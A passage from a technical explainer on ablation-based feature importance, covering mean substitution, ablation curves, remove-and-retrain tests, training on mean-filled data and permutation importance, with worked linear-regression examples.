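The mean of a numerical feature is usually less unusual as an input than a mask token, since similar values often appear in the training data. But substituting the mean can create combinations of feature values that do not appear there. Suppose that floor area and room count were equal to each other in every training home, and that the correct output was their sum. Any two weights that add up to 2 would fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent, the usual training method, would change both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference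 between them would stay at its random starting value.

| Starting weights | Final weights | Output at (2, 2) | Score of room count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 and −1 | 2 and 0 | 4 | 0 |

The three models agree on every home that could occur, but mean substitution moves the home to (2, 0), where they disagree. A penalty on large weights, one kind of prior, would favour equal weights whatever the starting point. At a correlation of 0.9 the data determine both weights, but gradient descent corrects an error in their difference 19 times more slowly than an error in their sum, so if training stops early, the weights still depend partly on their random starting values.

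Each score in the table still correctly describes its own model. Janzing and colleagues would argue that someone auditing one pricing program may want exactly that description. But it would be a mistake to conclude from a score that the housing data made room count important. An analyst can check that conclusion by training the model several times with different random seeds and comparing the scores.

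Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from text, none of which used a mean. They trained two kinds of language model with ten random seeds each and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. They used accuracy as a rough measure of how unfamiliar the altered text was to the models. Mask tokens and an attention mask, which stops the model from reading the removed words, worked best. On film reviews, replacing each removed word's internal representation with zeros lowered one model's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than mask tokens did.

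Filling the gaps with plausible words from another language model, the closest of the five methods to conditional sampling, was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method. This result is hard to interpret because plausible words can change a sentence's meaning, so accuracy may fall even if the text is entirely normal input for the model.

Sridhar and colleagues warn that developers can also exploit a model's off-distribution behaviour to hide its use of race or gender. For instance, a lender's program could use race for real applicants but switch to a harmless rule whenever the input looks artificial. An auditor who ran only ablated inputs would see the harmless rule.

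### Ablation curves

Researchers often judge an importance ranking by how quickly its ablation curve falls. The curve can plot the model's output or its accuracy. The deletion score is the sum of the outputs along the curve, so a lower score is better. For the insertion score, every feature starts out replaced and the highest-ranked ones are restored first, so a higher score is better.

Every point on such a curve except the one with all original values comes from an altered input, so problems with the fill value also affect the curve. Jain and colleagues tested four rankings of image patches on a ResNet, using black as the fill: LIME's rankings for that network, for a copy trained with another seed, and for a vision transformer, plus a random ranking. All four changed the network's predictions at roughly the same rate. On the transformer, where the researchers dropped patches instead of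 blacking them out, the transformer's own ranking changed its predictions most and the random ranking had little effect.

The ResNet's rankings also depended on the fill. When the researchers ran LIME with eight fill colours, none of which was the mean colour, the top patches from any two colours agreed little more than random choices would.

### Rankings that change with the baseline

Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 ways of replacing pixels. The replacements included zero, the mean and median colours of the dataset, the mean colour of each photograph, several kinds of noise and shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking by deletion score changed substantially with the replacement, so a researcher could make a favoured method look good by choosing a replacement that suits it.

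In a linear model, removing the largest contributions first gives the lowest deletion score. A feature's contribution is weight × value under zero replacement but weight × (value − mean) under mean substitution, which explains the earlier linear-model results from Picard and colleagues.

Their result for added noise, which favours ranking features by weight alone, has a sign error in its proof. The noise lies between 0 and 1 and averages ½, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the output. Starting with the largest weights therefore gives the highest score. Ranking by weight would be best if the noise lay between −1 and 0.

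With that change, a three-feature model illustrates all three cases. Feature *a* has weight 1, value 12 and mean 11; *b* has weight 2, value 5 and mean 1; *c* has weight 3, value 2 and mean 1. The original output is 28. The table gives the deletion score, summed over the three steps.

| Order of removal | Zero | Mean | Noise between −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | **22** | 62 | 79 |
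| *b*, *c*, *a* | 30 | **53** | 77.5 |
| *c*, *b*, *a* | 34 | 58 | **77** |

Each ranking of the features scores best under one of the two replacements. Feature *a* ranks first when features are replaced by zero, because its value is large, and last when they are replaced by their means, because its value is close to average. An ablation curve with mean substitution therefore favors rankings that measure how far each feature is from its average, and a method designed to measure something else will score badly even if it is correct.

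Insertion scores ranked the methods more consistently on the ResNet, but Picard and colleagues don't consider them more trustworthy. They measured how unusual each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, since the process starts with an image made entirely of replacement pixels. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data. The stable insertion ranking may therefore mainly reflect how quickly each method brings the image back close to the training data. A combined score, insertion minus deletion, also changed with the baseline.

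The researchers want a baseline to remove information while keeping the input close to the data. None of the 11 baselines did both well, and those that removed more information generally produced stranger images. The home at (2, 2) shows the same conflict. Replacing its room count with the conditional mean keeps the home close to the data, but the output only falls from 4 to 3.8 because floor area still supplies most of the information. Using the ordinary mean lowers the output to 2 but moves the home far from the data.

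Realistic replacements can also restore the evidence the analyst wants to remove. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. If an image generator fills in the removed background, it adds snow again, and the classifier still predicts a husky.

Their proposed alternative is an image optimized for each network to bring the activations feeding its last layer as close to zero as possible. It balanced the two aims better than the other baselines did. But the image differs greatly between networks, so it can't serve as a common standard, and the optimizer may not find the best solution.

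### Sanity checks for tabular curves

Hameed and colleagues add three checks to ablation curves for tabular data. Members of the same team show all three on a curve that uses mean substitution in Capital One's introduction, *Ablation studies to validate XAI methods for tabular data*.

- **A model trained on shuffled labels.** Its accuracy shows what a model can achieve without useful information. If the curve falls below this level, the altered inputs are probably misleading the model.
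- **Added random features.** The analyst adds several columns of pure noise before training and notes where the ranking places them. Any real feature ranked below the noise probably doesn't matter, so the analyst should ignore that part of the curve.
- **A random order of removal.** A useful ranking should make performance fall faster than this does.

The shuffled-label check can reveal a strong missingness bias. Suppose 70% of patients are healthy, but the model predicts "ill" when every feature is at its mean. Its accuracy at the end of the curve is 30%, while a model trained on shuffled labels could reach about 70% by always predicting "healthy". If the bias is toward the majority class instead, the model predicts "healthy", its accuracy ends at 70%, and the check doesn't reveal the bias.

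Hameed and colleagues trained small neural networks on one synthetic and four public datasets. They replaced features with the median, random draws from the data or the most distant possible value, but not with the mean. The synthetic data came from a formula with known weights, so they could work out how a correct performance curve should fall. The median and random draws gave curves of about the right shape. With the most distant values, performance collapsed within the first 15% of features replaced and fell below the shuffled-label level.

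The researchers compared the replacements across all datasets by measuring the area between the curve and the shuffled-label level wherever the curve fell below that level. They left out features ranked below the noise. When features were ranked separately for each case, the area averaged 0.007 with the median, 0.008 with random draws and 0.024 with the most distant values. The mean should behave much like the median when a feature's distribution is roughly symmetric, but these results don't cover strongly skewed features, where the two can be far apart.

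A curve can also pass the shuffled-label check for reasons unrelated to the quality of the ranking. On census data with many categorical features, even the most distant values didn't always push the curve below the limit. The researchers replaced each category with another real category chosen at random, which kept those columns realistic. The random-order check detects a different problem, and would have exposed the one in Jain and colleagues' test, where LIME's ranking for the ResNet did no better than chance.

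## Training a model on mean-substituted data

A fixed model's predictions on mean-filled inputs depend partly on how it handles combinations of values absent from its training data. One remedy is to add mean-filled inputs to that data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) argues that a replacement value counts as uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way. The training data then include cases such as a very large home with an average number of rooms, so a change in the prediction is more likely to reflect lost information.

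Training on mean-substituted data also produces a different model. A model can ignore the room count if floor area is always available and fully determines the price, but when floor area is often replaced by its mean, the model makes smaller errors by also using the room count.

### What least squares learns

Liu and colleagues derive the new model exactly for linear regression, using the random replacement described earlier at an ablation rate of *p*. As the number of ablated cases grows, the least-squares coefficients approach

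[(1 − *p*)Σ + *pD*]⁻¹*c*.

Here Σ is the table of the features' variances and covariances, *D* is the same table with every covariance set to zero, and *c* lists each feature's covariance with the response.

The derivation starts from the equation that least-squares coefficients *b* satisfy on the original data, Σ*b* = *c*. Replacement multiplies the features' variances by 1 − *p*, their covariances with each other by (1 − *p*)² and their covariances with the response by 1 − *p*. The equation becomes

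[(1 − *p*)²Σ + *p*(1 − *p*)*D*]*b* = (1 − *p*)*c*,

because (1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*, as the variances require. Dividing both sides by 1 − *p* and solving for *b* gives the result. It is the ordinary least-squares solution with the covariances between features multiplied by 1 − *p* and everything else unchanged. If the features are uncorrelated, the coefficients stay the same at any ablation rate below 1.

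Suppose the price in the running example equals the floor area. The room count then has no effect of its own, but its covariance with price is still 0.9. The table gives the coefficients and the predicted price of the home at (2, 1.8), whose true price is 2.

| Ablation rate | Weight of floor area | Weight of room count | Predicted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 2.05 |
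| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 2.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 3.32 |
| Approaching 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 3.62 |

When *p* is close to 1, nearly every case with an intact feature has only one. Each coefficient then approaches the slope from a regression on that feature alone, which is 1 for floor area and 0.9 for room count. The model therefore counts size almost twice when a home has both values intact.

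This change also affects importance scores. Mean substitution gives this home's room count a local score of 0 in the original model and 0.56 × 1.8, or about 1, in the model trained at *p* = 0.5. An auditor checking whether a pricing program uses the room count must therefore score the program itself rather than a retrained version.

### One set of weights for every pattern

The linear model predicts too high a price for complete homes because it uses the same weights no matter which features are missing. The next table compares its predictions at *p* = 0.5 with the best possible ones, assuming a joint normal distribution.

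| Original values kept | Best prediction | Linear model trained at *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | *x*₁ | 0.75*x*₁ + 0.56*x*₂ |
| Floor area only | *x*₁ | 0.75*x*₁ |
| Room count only | 0.9*x*₂ | 0.56*x*₂ |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The original model has a mean squared error of 0 on complete inputs and 0.50 on inputs ablated at this rate. Training on ablated data lowers the error on ablated inputs to 0.37 but raises the error on complete inputs to 0.12. The best predictions for each ablation pattern would give errors of 0 on complete inputs and 0.30 on ablated ones, which means that much of the damage comes from the model being linear.

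*Minimax rate of consistency for linear models with missing values* (2022) gives the best predictor when the response is a linear function of the complete features plus noise. This predictor uses the original weights and replaces each missing value with its expected value, given the observed values and which features are missing. Each pattern of missing features therefore has its own formula, and ten features have 1,024 possible patterns.

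*Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing values* (Le Morvan, Prost and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for normally distributed features, a single formula can cover all patterns of missing values if it multiplies the observed values by indicators of what is missing. In the housing example, the formula needs a term that adds 0.9 × room count only when the floor area is missing. The paper also shows that ReLU neural networks can learn the best predictor, given enough data.

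### A penalty on contributions that cancel

Liu and colleagues also describe the linear result as a penalty. A feature's contribution to a linear prediction is its coefficient times its value. Training on mean-substituted data is equivalent to training on the original data while minimizing

mean squared error − *p* × sum of cov(*b*ⱼ*x*ⱼ, *b*ₖ*x*ₖ) over all *j* ≠ *k*,

where the sum counts each pair of features twice. The variance of the prediction is the sum of the contributions' variances plus these covariances. The penalty is therefore *p* times

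sum of the contributions' variances − variance of the prediction.

In matrix form this difference is *b*ᵀ*Db* − *b*ᵀΣ*b*, and the mean squared error is *b*ᵀΣ*b* − 2*b*ᵀ*c* plus a constant. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives (1 − *p*)Σ*b* + *pDb* = *c*, the same equation as before.

The penalty is positive when contributions tend to cancel. Suppose the response is floor area minus room count, which is high for homes with unusually large rooms. Ordinary least squares gives weights of 1 and −1. For a large home, the two contributions nearly cancel, so replacing either feature with its mean causes a big error. Training at *p* = 0.5 shrinks the weights to 0.18 and −0.18.

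When contributions reinforce each other, the penalty is negative and acts as a reward. In the earlier example, where price equals floor area, weights of 1 and 0 give a penalty of zero. Weights of 0.75 and 0.56 add 0.12 to the error but give a penalty of −0.38.

When two features are almost perfectly correlated, the reward is greatest if both contribute equally. Liu and colleagues consider this good for robustness, which is true if one of the two measurements might fail. But it is a drawback for a researcher who wants to learn from the weights which feature the response depends on.

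### The contrast with inverted dropout

For linear regression, Liu and colleagues find that inverted dropout, which fills with zeros and scales up the kept values, adds a different penalty:

*p*/(1 − *p*) × sum of (variance + mean²) × coefficient².

This penalizes large coefficients even if the features are uncorrelated. With standardized features, it is the ridge regression penalty, which shrinks coefficients toward zero. In the example where price equals floor area, inverted dropout at *p* = 0.5 gives weights of 0.37 and 0.28, exactly half of those from mean substitution. For the home at (2, 1.8), it predicts 1.25, which is too low, while mean substitution predicts 2.51, which is too high. As *p* approaches 1, the weights from inverted dropout approach zero, while those from mean substitution approach the single-feature slopes.

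The penalty includes the squared mean, so the effect of inverted dropout depends on how the analyst records a feature. The four houses from the first section have a mean age of 40 years and a variance of 250. In a regression on age alone, inverted dropout at *p* = 0.5 multiplies the coefficient by 250/2,100, or 0.12. If the analyst records the year of construction instead, with a mean of 1986, the coefficient falls to less than 0.01% of its original size. The two columns carry the same information, and mean substitution has the same effect on both.

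The ridge connection also appears in research on data with real gaps. In *Naive imputation implicitly regularizes high-dimensional linear models*, Ayme, Boyer and colleagues (2023) prove that when values are missing completely at random, filling the gaps with zeros acts much like ridge regression, and the resulting bias vanishes in high dimension. The two-feature housing example is therefore close to a worst case. With fifty overlapping measures of a home's size, the kept ones could largely make up for the replaced ones.

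### Tests on deep networks

A neural network has no such formula for its weights, so Liu and colleagues tested whether the same tendencies appear. They used three tabular datasets:

- HELOC, with 9,861 home-equity credit records, to predict a credit-risk score
- Census, with 48,842 people, to predict whether income exceeds $50,000
- Telco, with 7,043 telephone customers, to predict who leaves

They trained networks with 0 to 10 hidden layers, ten times each with different random seeds. They measured contributions with integrated gradients, using the feature means as the baseline. This method uses the average slope along the path from the baseline in place of a coefficient.

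On all three datasets and at every depth, a higher rate of mean substitution lowered the penalty on cancelling contributions, and a higher rate of inverted dropout lowered the penalty on large coefficients. Mean substitution raised the penalty on large coefficients. This agrees with the linear theory, in which mean substitution moves the coefficients toward single-feature slopes instead of shrinking them to zero.

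The experiments show that deep networks change in the direction the linear theory predicts, but not that they minimize either penalty. The contributions were measured with integrated gradients, which miss the contribution of a feature at its mean. Predictive performance generally fell as the ablation rate rose, apart from an insignificant improvement on Census at low rates, so anyone who trains this way should check how much accuracy the model loses on complete inputs.

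### Learning that the mean stands for a missing value

A more flexible model can avoid the compromise a linear model has to make, because it can learn that a value exactly equal to the mean has usually been filled in. Josse, Prost and Varoquaux (2019) give a simple case in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*. Let *X* be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the response be *X*² plus noise. A model trained on complete data outputs 0.5² = 1/4 at the mean, 0.5. When *X* is missing, the best prediction is the average of *X*², which is 1/3. A sufficiently flexible model trained on mean-filled data will learn to output 1/3 at exactly 0.5 and about 1/4 at 0.499 and 0.501.

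Josse and colleagues prove that this works in general under the following assumptions:

- The features are continuous, with a positive density throughout their range, and the response is a bounded function of them plus independent noise.
- Given the features that are always present, the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself.
- The analyst fills the gaps with the same constant in training and in use.
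- The learning algorithm is universally consistent, meaning that its error approaches the lowest achievable level as the data grow, whatever their distribution.

Under these conditions, the model's predictions approach the best possible ones for incomplete inputs. The constant needn't be the mean. A continuous feature almost never equals the chosen constant by chance, so the constant can mark a value as missing. Linear regression fails the last condition because it can't learn a separate output for a single value.

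In *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021) extend the result to gaps in any or all features, whatever their cause, and to almost all smooth rules for filling them. They still assume continuous features and unlimited data. They also warn that the best function of the filled-in data may be discontinuous, like the isolated jump to 1/3 at 0.5, which can make it hard to learn. Even filling gaps with conditional means generally leaves discontinuities.

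Continuity matters because many real features take only a few values. *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) shows that learning after imputation is optimal only if the learner can almost always tell which values were originally missing. Suppose the mean room count is exactly 3, a fifth of all homes have three rooms, and the analyst replaces half the counts with the mean. Five-sixths of the 3s in the training data are then replacements. Unless other features help distinguish the two groups, a model will treat a genuine three-room home mostly as a home with an unknown room count. The problem doesn't arise for a yes-or-no feature with a mean of 0.3, because no real case has that value.

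A missingness indicator removes the ambiguity. It is an extra column that contains 1 if the analyst replaced the value and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example, a model with this column can output *X*² for real values and 1/3 for missing ones, without a jump at 0.5.

*Imputation for prediction* (Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2024) tested missingness indicators on 19 regression datasets after deleting 20% or 50% of the values at random. It compared mean imputation with three more elaborate methods, using a simple neural network, a transformer for tables and XGBoost. Indicators generally improved predictions, even though random gaps carry no information about the response. The benefit disappeared when the indicators were shuffled within each case, which preserved the number of gaps but not their positions, so the improvement came from identifying which values were imputed.

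More realistic replacements helped little. For XGBoost, a 0.3 increase in the *R*² of the imputed values, where 1 is perfect, corresponded to a gain of only about 0.0075 in the *R*² of its predictions. This supports using the mean as a fill value for a model trained to handle it, but not for one trained only on complete data.

Accurate predictions also don't guarantee the same explanations. Vo and colleagues compared ways of filling gaps before training and found that lower prediction error did not necessarily mean more accurate Shapley values. In the housing example, the model trained at *p* = 0.5 predicts prices for homes with missing data better than the original does, yet it gives weight to a feature that doesn't affect the price.

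### Surrogates that leave the original model alone

An analyst can keep the original model and train a second one, a surrogate, to handle missing features. Covert and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Take an input and choose at random which features to remove.
2. Fill the removed features with a fixed value and, if possible, give the surrogate the indicators too.
3. Train the surrogate to match the original model's output on the complete input.

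Covert and colleagues show that the best surrogate under squared error outputs the original model's average prediction given the kept features. Once trained, the surrogate is a fast way to approximate conditional sampling, because the analyst runs it only once for each set of removed features instead of drawing many samples from a distribution that is hard to estimate.

A surrogate differs from a predictor trained on incomplete data in its training target. The faulty model from the second section has a mistaken weight of 5 on room count. A good surrogate for it reproduces the output of 11 that conditional sampling gave, while a model trained on the true prices would output 3.8. The surrogate is the right choice for explaining the faulty model.

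A surrogate still inherits the dispute over conditional sampling, because it can give credit to a feature that the original model ignores.

Covert and colleagues note that if every subset of features is equally likely to be kept during training, nearly all the training examples keep about half of the features. With 20 features, only about one example in 50,000 is missing exactly one. An analyst who wants to score features one at a time should include many more such examples, because otherwise the surrogate will be least reliable on the inputs used to compute those scores.

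### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues use retraining for another purpose, to test whether an importance ranking is any good. Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method under study.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the mean of each colour channel.
3. Train a new network from random starting weights on the altered training images.
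4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat the training five times.

A good ranking should put the useful pixels first, so that removing the top-ranked pixels causes a large drop in accuracy. The researchers tested 18 ranking methods with ResNet-50 on ImageNet and collections of bird and food photographs.

The network classified the original ImageNet images with 76.68% accuracy. When the researchers replaced a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels with the mean, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed, and much of the original network's loss of accuracy came from the unfamiliar input.

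Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient method) are all common, but by this test they did no better than random rankings and often did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from 15 noisy copies of an image, did far better than random.

### Which model does the test describe?

*GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR measures a series of retrained models, so its results reflect how well a method finds the key features of the dataset more than how well it explains a particular model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate is not the one that produced the rankings. They reply that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. This is reasonable, because if the original model hadn't used those inputs, the new network could have relied on the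 ones it did use. But if accuracy doesn't drop, the original model may have ignored the removed inputs, or it may have used them while other inputs carried the same information.

Redundancy can hide much of a feature's role. Suppose a model prices homes by floor area alone. If an analyst removes floor area and retrains, the new model uses the room count and still explains 81% of the variance in price. If room count and floor area had a correlation of 1, the new model would explain all of the variance, and ROAR couldn't distinguish the feature the original model used from the one it ignored.

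Hooker and colleagues support retraining with an artificial dataset that also illustrates the objection. All 16 of its features contain the same strong noise, and four also contain a weak signal about the label. The researchers used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 features without the signal first. As they removed those 12, a least-squares model lost accuracy quickly without retraining, but with retraining it kept its accuracy until they reached the four informative features. They conclude that only the test with retraining correctly identifies the ranking as bad.

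But the original model did use the 12 features. They share the noise of the other four, so least squares gives them weights that help subtract it. Replacing them with their means leaves that noise in the prediction, while a retrained model can cancel it using the informative features alone. The test without retraining therefore correctly shows that the original model relied on the 12 features, even though ROAR correctly shows that a model can predict the target without them.

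### Clues in the mask, and later variants

ROAR can also leak information through the pattern of replaced pixels, because the ranking method chooses which pixels to replace. Random replacement avoids this problem. If a method removes exactly the pixels that show a bird, it leaves a bird-shaped patch of uniform colour, and a retrained network can learn to recognize the outline. ROAD (remove and debias), a variant that Rong and co-workers proposed in 2022, aims to reduce this leakage.

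Song, Cha and Seo (2023) find in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that ROAR and ROAD favour blurry importance maps. They blurred the maps from several methods without using the images or the model, so the blurring could not add information about the model. In the 2026 version of their paper, blurring still improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

On bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed half of each image at random, without using any knowledge of the model. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed one rectangle, probably because a network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but not a large missing block. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the blurriness of attribution maps alongside their ROAR scores.

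*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) identifies another fault, called the sign issue. Many methods give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so strongly negative pixels remain, and a retrained network can use them as evidence. A stripe that suggests "tiger" more than "cat" may still help to distinguish a cat from a car. Ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores avoids this. The results of Hooker and colleagues are consistent with this. When they squared the scores, which produces the same ranking, the three common methods did slightly better than random.

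Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-ranked pixels and remove the rest, so a good ranking should preserve accuracy. In their KAFT-C variant, they freeze the model's hidden layers and retrain only the final classification layer to stay closer to the original model. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs, KAFT-C runs about 100 times faster than full retraining.

On three small image datasets with 90% of pixels removed, ROAR ranked plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all below random. The variants that keep the top pixels consistently ranked integrated gradients first. Cai and colleagues count this as a success because they expected that order from theory. The argument is partly circular, since integrated gradients compares each image with the same baseline that the test uses to fill removed pixels. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the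 top pixels, and found that it barely distinguished between the methods.

KAFT-C's designers combined it with a matching test that removes the most relevant pixels first, and measured the area between the two accuracy curves. On ImageNet, they unexpectedly found that integrated gradients scored 21.5 for a ResNet-50 but only 3.3 for a Swin transformer, where its curves were almost indistinguishable from random. Averaging integrated gradients over noisy copies of the input raised the transformer's score to 30.

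## Importance scores under mean substitution, marginal sampling, conditional sampling and refitting

ROAR uses retraining to evaluate a whole ranking of features, but refitting can also score a single feature. For least-squares regression, one short calculation gives this score and the scores from the other removal schemes.

### The rise in squared loss

Let β be the feature's coefficient, *x* its value in some case and *v* the value that replaces it. If the model's original error on that case is *e*, the replacement changes the error to *e* + β(*x* − *v*), and its square is

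*e*² + 2β*e*(*x* − *v*) + β²(*x* − *v*)².

Averaged over the data, the first term is the original loss. The middle term averages to zero because least-squares errors have zero mean and zero covariance with every feature. Therefore

score = β² × average of (*x* − *v*)².

The schemes differ only in how far *v* tends to be from *x*. With mean substitution, the average squared distance is the feature's variance. Permutation, the most common form of marginal sampling, shuffles the feature's column so that each case gets the value of a random case. The average squared difference between two independent values from the same distribution is twice the variance, so the score is double that of mean substitution.

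Replacing a feature with its conditional mean removes only the part that the other features can't predict. If the feature's average depends linearly on the others, the average squared distance between the feature and its conditional mean is the variance left over once the others are known. Conditional sampling adds the spread of the draws around that mean, which again doubles the score.

Refitting gives the same score as substituting the conditional mean. When the analyst drops a feature *x* and refits by least squares, the coefficients of the remaining features change in the proportions that best predict *x*. The new model therefore makes the same predictions as the old one with *x* replaced by its linear prediction from the other features.

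The table applies the formulas to the running example, where β = 1 and both features have variance 1.

| Removal scheme | Score | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean substitution | β² × variance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Permutation | 2β² × variance | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Conditional mean | β² × leftover variance | 1 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Refitting | β² × leftover variance | 1 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
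| Conditional sampling | 2β² × leftover variance | 2 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

The result for refitting holds for the four houses from the first section. Floor area has a coefficient of 2 and a variance of 500. Age accounts for 8% of that variance, which leaves 460, so the formula gives an increase in average squared error of 2² × 460 = 1,840. A regression of price on age alone has an average squared error of 1,851.5, which is 1,840 more than the original model's 11.5.

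Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, derive the scores for permutation, conditional sampling and refitting. They also derive a score for shuffling a column and then training a new model on the shuffled data. According to their theorem, this score is twice the score from dropping the column, but the two should be about equal because the new model gives a column of noise a coefficient close to zero.

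### The factor of two

Permutation scores are twice as large because the analyst computes the loss for one random draw at a time. If the analyst averages the model's outputs over *K* draws for each case before computing the loss, the factor falls from 2 to 1 + 1/*K*, or 1.1 with ten draws. With many draws, a linear model's average output equals its output at the mean, so marginal sampling and mean substitution give the same score.

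Covert and colleagues define a feature's global contribution using the loss of the averaged prediction, so under their definition the room count would score 0.19 instead of 0.38 with conditional sampling. This factor of two is the same for every feature in a linear model, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but it does matter when comparing a permutation score from one program with a mean-substitution score from another.

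Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for nonlinear models in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. If the model predicts perfectly and the loss is squared error, a feature's importance score under conditional sampling is exactly twice its total index. This index, which comes from the simulation literature, is the average variance that remains in the output once every other feature is fixed.

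In a nonlinear model, the mean-substitution score has no fixed ratio to the permutation score. When the features are independent and the model is accurate, the mean-substitution score is half the permutation score, plus the squared gap between the model's average output over the feature and its output at the feature's mean, averaged over the other features. For the model *x*² with a standard normal feature, the permutation score is 4. The average output is 1 and the output at the mean is 0, so the mean-substitution score is 2 + 1 = 3.

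### Two groups of schemes

The formulas for mean substitution and permutation don't include the other features, so these two scores stay at 1 and 2 as the correlation between floor area and room count approaches 1. The other three scores fall toward zero. Mean substitution and permutation measure how strongly the model responds to the room count, while the other three methods measure what the room count adds once the floor area is known.

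Neither group's scores add up to the importance of the pair. Replacing both features with their means raises the loss by 3.8, the variance of their sum. The single-feature scores add up to 2 under mean substitution and to 0.38 under refitting. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and retrain, since no single-feature score measures the joint effect. They also point out that dividing each score in the second group by the leftover variance undoes the effect of correlation. In a linear model, this recovers β².

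### The ten-feature simulation

Hooker and Mentch tested whether permutation still ranks features correctly when the model is flexible. They simulated an outcome as the weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, with each feature uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The first five features had a coefficient of 1, and the other five had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5.

All the features were independent except the first two, which the researchers joined with a Gaussian copula. The copula gives the two the dependence of a joint normal distribution while each keeps its own range. The researchers trained three models on 2,000 cases at a time: a linear regression, a neural network with 20 hidden units, and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They repeated this 50 times and ranked the features by permutation score.

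When the features were uncorrelated, all three models ranked them in line with their coefficients. When two features had a copula correlation of 0.9, the linear models kept the correct ranking, but the forests and networks ranked the correlated pair above the three other features with the same coefficient, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2.

In a second version, the pair had coefficients of 0.8, so they should have ranked below the features with a coefficient of 1. In small samples, correlation made the pair look more important than those features. More data removed this error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. Even with 5,000 cases, the strongly correlated pair's average rank stayed above the correct value.

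### Extrapolation

Hooker and Mentch attribute the inflated ranks to extrapolation, meaning predictions for inputs far from any training data. Shuffling one of two correlated features pairs some high values of one with low values of the other, a combination that almost never occurs in the training data.

To see how forests predict in the empty corners, they simulated an outcome that depended only on the first of two correlated features. Near the data, the forest's predictions changed with the first feature and hardly at all with the second, but in the empty corners they changed with both. A tree has no cases in an empty corner, so it uses the average of a neighbouring region, and it is random whether that region matches the corner on the first feature or the second. Shuffling the second feature therefore changes the forest's predictions even though the outcome doesn't depend on it.

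Neural networks had a different problem. When trained on different samples of the same kind, they agreed closely near the data but disagreed widely in the corners of the feature space. The erratic predictions there raise the loss after a feature is shuffled, which makes the feature look important.

Extrapolation accounts for only part of the inflation in correlated features' importance scores. Hooker and Mentch add that two correlated features with similar effects produce a stronger joint signal, so a forest splits on them more often and fits them better near the edges of the data.

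### How far the finding applies to mean substitution

Hooker and Mentch didn't test mean substitution. In a linear model it should rank features correctly, as permutation does, because both scores are proportional to β² times the variance. In flexible models it should cause less extrapolation on average. The mean is never at the end of a feature's range, so substituting it can't move a case to the opposite corner. In the running example, the average squared Mahalanobis distance was half as large with mean substitution as with random draws.

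But a smaller distance doesn't guarantee a smaller error. Suppose floor area and room count, each rescaled to run evenly from 0 to 1, are almost identical in the data, and the price equals the floor area. A decision tree could split first on room count at 0.5 and then split finely on floor area within each half. Homes with a room count below 0.5 all have floor areas below about 0.5, so the tree never predicts a price above about 0.5 for them, or below about 0.5 for the other homes.

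Shuffling the room counts sends half of the homes to the wrong side of the first split and raises the loss by about 0.042. Setting every room count to its mean sends all the homes to the same side, which is also wrong for half of them, so the loss rises by the same amount. The room count should score zero because it doesn't affect the price, so mean substitution does no better than permutation here.

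Covert and colleagues found that the two methods also gave similar scores for a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Both gave noisy scores, with negative importance for many pixels in the centre of the image, where the digits are.

### Restricted permutation

Borgonovo and colleagues propose several ways to keep shuffled values close to the data. The main one works as follows:

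1. Convert each feature to a normal score according to its rank, so that a value at the 84th percentile becomes about 1.
2. Predict the feature's score from the scores of the other features.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the cases and add them to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the feature's original units.

In the running example, a home with a floor area of 2 receives a room count of 1.8 plus another home's prediction error. Converting to ranks keeps every new value within the feature's observed range, which shuffling the errors alone does not. If a Gaussian copula describes the data, the altered cases have exactly the same distribution as real ones. A second method uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that imitate their joint distribution.

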